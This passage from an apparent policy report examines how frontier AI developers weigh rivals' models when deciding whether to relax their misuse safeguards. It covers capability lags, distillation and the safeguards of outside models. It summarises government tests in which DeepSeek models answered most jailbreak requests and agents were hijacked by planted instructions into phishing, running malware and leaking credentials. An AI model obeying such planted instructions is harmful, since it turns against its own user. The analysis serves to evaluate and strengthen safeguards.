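extra successful misuse = N × Δb × (1 − s × q)

N is the number of attempts to misuse the covered model, and Δb is the fall in the share of those attempts that its safeguards block. The share of blocked users who would switch to the rival is s. The rival's usefulness to them relative to the covered model is q, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for any safeguards the rival has. For simplicity, we assume that everyone who gets past the covered developer's safeguards succeeds.

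Suppose 100 people try to misuse the covered model, and its developer relaxes the safeguards so that they block 60% of attempts instead of 95%. Of those blocked, 80% would switch to a rival's model that is half as useful. Then

100 × 0.35 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 21

Counting outcomes for 100 people gives the same answer. With strict safeguards, 5 get through, 76 of the other 95 switch to the rival, and 38 of those succeed there, for a total of 43. With relaxed safeguards, 40 get through, 48 of the other 60 switch, and 24 of those succeed, for a total of 64.

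The example partly supports the argument for relaxing. Even with strict safeguards, 38 of the 43 successes happen on the rival's model, where the covered developer can't prevent them. Relaxing also adds fewer successes than the 35 it would add without a rival. But relaxing still raises the total by about half. In the table, only the rival changes, while the 100 attempts and the relaxation stay the same.

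| Share of blocked users who would switch (s) | Rival's relative usefulness (q) | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Relaxing safeguards adds nothing only if s × q = 1, meaning every blocked user would switch to the rival's model and find it just as useful. The value of q depends largely on how close outside models are to the frontier. The value of s depends on the people doing the switching, and Williams and colleagues give two reasons why it may be below 1. Would-be attackers may not know which model is the riskiest and may stick with a famous one. They may also find the riskier model hard to use, especially if they must move from a closed service to an open-weight model.

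Well-equipped attackers can switch more easily. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the added risk to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer. If they are right, a state-backed hacking team has a high s and an amateur has a low one. A covered developer's safeguards against amateurs would then keep much of their value after a powerful open-weight release. This matters for biological weapons because OpenAI's High threshold in that area is about help for novices.

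The difference may shrink over time. Once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, everyone else can skip that step. Companies also rent out access to open-weight models, so users may not need their own hardware. These companies can watch for misuse if they choose.

The formula probably understates the harm because it assumes an attacker uses only one of the models, when an attacker can use both. Williams and colleagues think a second risky model would likely give attackers some extra benefit, because models have different strengths. So relaxing safeguards could do some harm even if s and q were both 1.

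The example also keeps the number of attempts fixed. If a covered developer became known for lax safeguards, some people who otherwise wouldn't have tried anything might make an attempt. Twenty such people would add about 13 successes, raising the increase from 21 to about 34.

Developers also have to estimate s and q without seeing much of a rival's system. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer may overestimate a rival's capabilities because it relies on the rival's publicity, or underestimate the rival's safeguards because some of them are confidential. Even a developer's own model is hard to measure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them.

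Mistakes like these can make a developer badly underestimate how many successes relaxing its safeguards would add. If the developer in the example thought that s × q was 0.9 when it was really 0.4, it would expect between 3 and 4 more successes and would get 21. Commercial pressure makes overestimates of s × q more likely, because they support relaxing safeguards, which is cheaper.

Whether 21 extra successes would be acceptable depends on what the users are trying to do. Fewer refusals for millions of legitimate users could well justify 21 more successes at writing spam, but it's hard to think of any gain in convenience that would justify 21 more successes at making a biological weapon.

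### Risks where nobody switches

A rival's weak safeguards matter much less when the danger doesn't come from users looking for a model that will comply. Chatbots can give bad medical advice, worsen someone's mental illness or help with a suicide attempt. Williams and colleagues argue that the total number of these accidents depends on how many people use models with weak protections. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a covered developer's chatbot probably wouldn't have gone looking for equally bad advice from a rival's. In the formula, s is close to zero, so weaker safeguards do nearly their full harm.

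The same is true of loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer's oversight. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing such an event and a second has its own 1% chance, the combined chance is almost 2%, so the second developer has roughly doubled the danger. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make the total risk greater than the sum of their separate risks.

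Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using marginal risk mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. They contrast these with dangers that AI creates, such as a rogue system, for which there is no earlier level of risk to subtract.

Some critics think the concept of marginal risk does more harm than good. The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that it gives developers an excuse for taking unacceptable risks. It also argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the danger should be only three to ten times smaller than the whole. A commenter objected with an example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance. If that means the chance of causing a catastrophe, two developers create a 96% chance of at least one catastrophe, and the third raises it by only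 3.2 percentage points, to 99.2%.

The commenter's arithmetic works, but only because the first two developers have already made a catastrophe nearly certain. If each developer's chance of causing one were 1%, the third would add 0.98 percentage points to the total risk, almost the full 1 point. A developer that uses the 80% example to excuse its own risk is also claiming that a catastrophe is almost certain, which would be a better reason to try to stop the other two developers than to join them.

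The post also compares AI developers to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous for research. Suppose a lab with poor security has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second lab with equally poor security wouldn't make the first one safer. Williams and colleagues find a version of marginal reasoning in biology, where the added risk may seem fairly low if another lab starts work on a virus that several labs already study. But those labs work under strict regulation.

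Stealing a model's weights is closer to misuse. Thieves who fail to break into one developer may switch to another, but they can also steal both models and use both. A covered developer's newest model is worth stealing mainly because nothing as good is available for download. If an equally capable open-weight model exists, thieves gain little, and less security may be reasonable. Google DeepMind allows for this in its September 2025 framework, and Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice as allowing the same comparison for security. They find it less clear whether the code allows it for safeguards against misuse.

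### Which world to compare with

Developers can compare a model with baselines other than rivals' current models, and the choice of baseline can decide whether the model looks dangerous. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

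The table below uses invented numbers. A developer is about to release a model, and with that model available there would be 17 serious attacks a year.

| Baseline | Attacks a year in the baseline | Attacks the new model seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 7 |
| The world as it was in a fixed past year | 11 | 6 |
| The developer's own last model | 14 | 3 |
| Rivals' current models | 16 | 1 |
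| The models rivals are expected to release next | 18 | None |

The new model is the same in every row. Its developer could say it causes seven attacks a year or none, and defend either figure.

Researchers and governments already use several of these baselines. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) compares AI-assisted hacking with traditional methods, which is close to a no-AI baseline. California's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar effect. OpenAI uses 2021 as its fixed year for biological and chemical weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier one. Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use, so readers may not know which of the table's baselines a reassuring claim relies on.

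Other industries rarely judge a product's safety by comparing it with a careless competitor's. European transport regulators follow the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

Models that rivals are expected to release are the weakest baseline, because they aren't out yet. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers include them in the baseline, each may behave recklessly "in part because it reasons that its competitors will behave recklessly". Suppose two companies both plan strong safeguards, but each expects the other to cut corners. Both then cut corners, and each can cite the other's conduct as proof that its forecast was right. If both had waited to see what the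 other did, neither would have had a reason to weaken its safeguards.

### How small increases add up

A baseline that includes the latest models rises every time somebody releases a more dangerous one. Suppose ten releases each raise the risk by 5% over the level before them, and everyone agrees that 5% is tolerable. Each release would pass that test, but together they would raise the risk by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). If the developers had instead set a limit of 20% above a fixed starting point, the fourth release would have exceeded it (1.05^4 ≈ 1.22).

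The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of research on AI risks, calls this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. It recommends that companies or regulators set a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue for setting limits in advance, because companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. They also advise stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

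Other industries do limit total risk. American rocket launches used to have separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and regulators replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. An equivalent for AI would have to cover every developer's models at once. It would also require an estimate of their combined risk, and Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A fixed limit on what models can do would be easier to check, though it would measure the danger less directly.

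Safeguards can also ratchet downwards, even between developers that both promise to stay stricter than their rivals. The promise prevents this only if they measure each other's safeguards accurately. Suppose companies A and B both start at 8 out of 10, and each underestimates the other's safeguards by a full point because some of them are hidden. Each sets its own level half a point above its estimate of the other's. A estimates B at 7 and drops to 7.5. B estimates A at 6.5 and drops to 7. A then estimates B at 6 and drops to 6.5. After four moves each, A is at 4.5 and B is at 4, and both believe they have been the stricter company all along.

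They keep falling because each company's error about the other is larger than its margin. If each had stayed a point and a half above its estimate of the other, neither would have relaxed. A promise to be "more protective" than a rival therefore does little to prevent this decline unless the margin is wide enough to cover mistakes about the rival. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins of safety for a similar reason, which is that estimates of risk and of how well safeguards work are both uncertain.

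### What if the risk is already irreversible?

Developers have a reasonable objection to fixed baselines. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier AI developers, acknowledges in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* that fixed baselines are consistent and give clear benchmarks, but warns that they could put a developer at a disadvantage if others use weaker safeguards. They can also hold a developer responsible for risks it can no longer reduce, such as those from weights that others have already published. Against a 2021 baseline, a new model might look very dangerous even though anyone can already download an equivalent one.

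The objection is right when a developer is estimating what its own safeguards will achieve, because that estimate has to count the models people can already download. Leaving them out would be like setting s to zero in the example, which gives 35 extra successes instead of 21.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a rival that keeps its model closed can still strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model, so the weakness may be temporary. Published weights also don't justify weak safeguards for capabilities they lack, such as when a covered developer's next model is better at designing weapons than anything available for download.

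Even the risk from published weights can fall. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that stronger defences and a more resilient society can keep marginal risk low as models improve. If software companies fix most of the vulnerabilities that an open-weight model can find, the model becomes less useful to attackers, even though it is still available. That lowers q and makes a covered developer's safeguards matter more again, so a developer that relaxed them when q was high would need to reconsider.

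Developers can use current models as a baseline to judge what their own safeguards will achieve, and a fixed year as a second baseline to track whether the total risk has become intolerable. Anthropic's rule on reporting absolute risk alongside marginal risk moves toward this approach. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. No developer can do the second part alone, since most of the combined risk may come from other companies' models.

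Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine is run by a different company, and none of them protects its workers. Each company can truthfully say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused the cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable anyway.

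Covered developers could end up in the same position. Suppose three of them have lax safeguards, and anyone blocked by one can easily get the same help from another. Then s × q is close to 1 for each company, so a company that tightened alone would prevent almost nothing. If a law made all three tighten together, blocked users could turn only to outside developers. If s × q were then 0.4, as in the earlier example, raising the blocked share from 60% to 95% would prevent 21 successes in every 100 attempts.

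## How close are the outside developers' models to the frontier?

A rival's model weakens the case for a covered developer's safeguards only if that model is nearly as useful to the people those safeguards block. Researchers usually express the gap between models as a capability lag, the time another group of models takes to match a frontier model's performance. Most estimates for 2026 are between three and eight months. But nobody seems to have measured the lag of outside developers as a group. The published studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones.

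Chinese developers, open-weight developers and developers outside the frontier laws are groups that overlap only in part. Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are Chinese, publish the weights of their best models, and seem to be mostly beyond the reach of the frontier duties in practice. But OpenAI, which is a covered developer, published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Alibaba is Chinese but offers Qwen3-Max only through an API. Reka AI is American, and its open-weight models are almost certainly too small for either law to cover.

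A developer can also move from one group to another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold.

### How to calculate a lag

The simplest method needs one score and two dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied it to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results on several hard benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks):

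lag = release date of the open-weight model − earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it scored 51. It lagged 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had already reached that score. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An open-weight model with a short lag can therefore still be well behind the best closed one, because the lag only measures how recently the best closed models were at its level.

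Epoch used a more careful method in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks. It then found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that model, and averaged the time between the two dates across all the days.

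Averaging the lag over time matters because it falls when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. If GLM-5.2 had stayed the best open-weight model for two months, its lag would have grown from 3.4 months to 5.4, for an average of 4.4. Estimates based only on release days therefore understate the average lag.

Epoch's test for "not significantly better" is lenient toward open-weight models. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's would raise the average lag from four months to six.

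Kimi K2.6, for example, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. That is above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). On best estimates alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. But its score and Gemini 3 Pro's are both uncertain by several points, so under the 5% rule it probably counts as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro too.

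The six-month figure also fits the gap in points better. The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag should mean a gap of about 5 points. Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), which is more than six months of progress at that pace. Six months is also the fairer figure for a covered developer that wants to say a rival's model matches its own, because failing to show that the rival's model is worse doesn't show that it is equal.

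The lag has not shrunk steadily. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged three months and about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites older estimates of 6 to 12 months.

### Why estimates for the same model differ

GLM-5.2 could be two to seven months behind the frontier, depending on who measured it and how. Z.ai put it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found a longer lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

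The disagreement was larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results indicated that it was about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5.

CAISI's method comes from exam scoring, where analysts work out how good the students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

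p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's capability by finding the values that best fit all the results, weighting five subjects equally. It reports capability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

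CAISI's individual results show where the two estimates part ways.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
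| PortBench, non-public | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |

One explanation is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks, whose questions they can study, and that open-weight developers do this more. Epoch gives this as a reason its own estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones. Applying that ratio to Epoch's estimate of four months would give a gap of nearly eight months.

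But this explanation doesn't fit the table perfectly, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and DeepSeek V4 Pro does badly on it too. The first two benchmarks are also too easy to distinguish current models well, whereas the last two require long stretches of work with tools. So difficulty and the kind of task probably explain some of the difference.

Private tests can also err in the other direction, by overstating the gap. The LessWrong post warns that people who test open-weight models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it rented itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. It also chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the scores, which matters because CAISI is hardly neutral. NIST, its parent agency, says CAISI's assignments include assessing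 "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition.

Leaderboard percentages can make the gap look even smaller. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence report that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind their American rivals, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on LiveBench, a public benchmark. It doesn't show how long DeepSeek would need to gain those 2.3 points, or whether the two models differ more on harder tasks.

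Reports that outside models are close to the frontier may influence covered developers more than careful measurements of the gap do. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that Americans keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations have consistently put its models behind over the past year. A covered developer that shares this impression would overestimate how much its rivals' models can replace its own.

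### Hacking, where the evidence is best

General scores are a rough guide to dangerous capabilities. The best direct evidence is about hacking. The most detailed study, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

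The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst might manage to work that usually takes a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

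The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish on its own. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier even when it was released. The institute gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to hack past a step or because it is bad at long projects.

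The institute probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. A lag in months also doesn't reflect price. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models always solved. An attacker with a small budget might therefore do more damage with the weaker model.

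The institute also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July, did not match it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

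The difference was larger for the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access. They add that the simulated network had no active defenders and was built to be breakable.

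Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* identifies Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, as the best open-weight model at hacking. In October, Epoch judged it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch also reported that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. A victim would have had to click only once. This shows that a model can be half a year behind the frontier and still be dangerous. It doesn't contradict Kimi K3's failure on Chrome, because the software and test conditions were different.

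The table lists estimates of how far the outside developers' models lag behind the frontier. One comes from a study of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised in his newsletter (*Import AI 452*). Another comes from 80,000 Hours' December article, *China's AI runs on American chips*.

| Source | Model or group | Ability | Lag in months |
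|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, daily average | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| *Import AI 452* | GLM-5 | Hacking | 5.7 |
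| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Best Chinese models | General | 6.5 |

### Frontier models that few people can use

All these lags depend on which closed models count as the frontier. Epoch can include only models with enough public test results, and it notes that leading developers don't always release their best models. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, a rival that matches it in August looks four months behind but is actually seven.

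Developers release some finished models only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. In CAISI's July report, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, and 21% for GLM-5.2. A developer could fairly cite GLM-5.2 when setting the hacking safeguards for a model like Opus 4.6, but not to justify releasing Mythos Preview to everyone.

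The lag behind Mythos also seems to be longer than the averages suggest. In December, when Mythos Preview was already eight months old, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to match it.

However, the tests overstate what attackers can get from covered developers. To measure the American models' full capabilities, CAISI switched off system-level safeguards, such as misuse classifiers, that are on for ordinary customers. A weaker model that answers harmful requests may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses them.

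### Biology, where nobody has published a lag

There doesn't seem to be any published estimate of how far open-weight or Chinese models lag in helping with biological weapons. The UK institute says its hacking results can't support conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it checked only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would have done badly on this safeguard test, and the result wouldn't have shown how capable it was.

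The few indirect results suggest that outside models know a lot of biology. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6%, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so newer models may well do better. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that frontier models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024. If open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind in these subjects too, they would have reached that baseline by the end of 2025.

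Two models with the same general score can differ greatly in biology, because a developer can make a model much worse at biology, without making it much worse at anything else, by removing dangerous biology from its training data. Casper and colleagues report that this has sharply reduced some models' knowledge of such topics, though one attempt with gpt-oss failed. Answering questions is also different from helping someone do laboratory work, which is closer to what a weapons maker would need.

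A covered developer that wants a baseline for hacking can cite existing measurements of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but for biology it would have to test the outside models itself. A general index that puts a rival six months behind would not be enough to "rigorously confirm" that the rival's model is High in biology, as section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework requires.

### Copying the frontier

Distillation may partly explain how close outside developers are to the frontier. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects its answers, ideally with the reasoning or the full record of a task, and trains its own model to reproduce them. It can also use the strong model to grade its own model's attempts. Distillation is cheaper than discovering good solutions by trial and error and doesn't require the strong model's weights.

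Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, in February 2026. It said the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence was matching internet addresses, details of the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had hidden behind third-party services to get around OpenAI's access limits.

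In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". It also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, so better account checks at Anthropic and OpenAI would not stop every transfer of capabilities to Chinese developers.

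*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese labs deny the accusations. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation more specifically in September 2025, alongside its *Nature* paper on R1. It said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, some copying is unintentional and happens because the web contains so much text written by covered developers' models.

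The accusers have a commercial interest in the outcome, and outsiders can't check their account records. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the copying helped. If each exchange with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3 and far too little to supply most of a model's knowledge. It could still matter a lot in the later stages of training, where developers use much less data and choose it more carefully. But the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek can't explain much of DeepSeek's success unless DeepSeek also copied from elsewhere.

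Nobody has measured how far behind these companies would be without distillation. Ahmed reports that Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October and that Chinese companies' lag could grow to nine months. But he also cites export controls on chips as a cause, so the extra months can't all be attributed to less distillation.

### How covered developers raise their own baseline

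If outside models are partly copies of covered developers' models, covered developers help create the baseline that their competitor clauses refer to. When a covered developer releases a stronger model, an outside developer can train on its outputs and publish the resulting weights. The covered developer can then cite the outside model as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

The model may be just as capable as the covered developer claims, but the usual comparison leaves out the harm the first release caused by helping an outside developer catch up sooner. In the invented example from the previous section, a new model adds one serious attack a year to the 16 that would happen with rivals' current models. Suppose its release also lets an outside developer publish an open-weight equivalent six months sooner, and that people use this copy for four attacks a year. The release then causes two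 more attacks through the copy, but measured against rivals' current models, it still seems to have added only one.

Safeguards may slow the copying of dangerous capabilities such as hacking. An outside developer can't easily train a model to write exploits by copying one that refuses to write them, or one it can't access. This could be one reason Kimi K3 did much worse at exploits than at general tasks, and The Decoder also suggests distillation as an explanation. The evidence is thin, since Moonshot AI may have just worked less on hacking. But if the explanation is right, a covered developer that relaxed its hacking safeguards because of Kimi K3 would give Moonshot better training material for its next model.

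A developer can cite a model that was copied from another developer's. OpenAI could invoke section 4.3 because of an open-weight model that learned from Claude, and the section does not exclude models that learned from OpenAI's own. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk is harder to satisfy, because it counts risks from other AI systems only if they are unavoidable. Before Anthropic releases a Claude model that others will copy, it is one of the few companies that can still avoid some of the risk from the copies.

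## How well protected are the outside developers' models?

OpenAI can cite a rival's model under section 4.3 only if the rival lacks comparable safeguards, however capable the model is. US government testers found very weak safeguards in DeepSeek's 2025 models. In 2026 they found better ones in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though anyone who downloads that model can modify it.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The result most relevant to competitor clauses is that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers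 something it would normally refuse. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

The original R1 had done no better. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 jailbreak prompts on it early that year, and that it had blocked none of them.

A rough calculation shows how much a rival's weak safeguards can matter. Suppose 100 people each use that technique to send a malicious request to an American model, and everyone it blocks then tries R1-0528. The American model answers 8, and R1-0528 answers about 86 of the other 92, so 94 people get a response. If R1-0528 were as strict as the American models, it would answer only about 7 of the 92, for a total of 15. The calculation assumes that the two models' refusals are independent, which they probably aren't, and not every response is useful. But R1-0528 is equally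 capable in both cases, so the whole difference comes from its safeguards.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking. As NIST explains, an attacker puts malicious instructions into something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, to try to get the agent to follow them instead of doing its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the US frontier models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

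The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, but *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates for one test. The original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the US models.

DeepSeek's poor result on hijacking gives a covered developer almost no reason to relax its own protections. The victim of a hijacking is usually the person using the agent, who does not want to switch to one that is easier to hijack.

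### Was the comparison fair?

Hartford, who makes uncensored models and so isn't neutral himself, calls CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objects that CAISI used private benchmarks nobody else can reproduce, and that it didn't test other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, or early American ones. He thinks DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak because the company spent less on safety training.

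He overlooks that gpt-oss, one of the four American models, is open-weight. But one open-weight American model isn't enough to show whether the problem lies with DeepSeek or with open-weight models in general. The cause matters for fixing the problem, but it doesn't change the baseline, because a user whom OpenAI blocks gets the same help from DeepSeek whatever the cause.

Hartford has a stronger point about the private benchmarks. Developers can't tune their models to these as easily, but outsiders have to trust CAISI. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used the evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates", which doesn't make CAISI easier to trust.

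CAISI's results also leave out any filters on DeepSeek's website and app, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated R1 as moderately safe by itself and much safer with the risk controls on its hosted service. An attacker can avoid those controls by downloading the model, so CAISI chose the right test for measuring the model's baseline safeguards, though it's a poor test of how careful DeepSeek is with its own customers.

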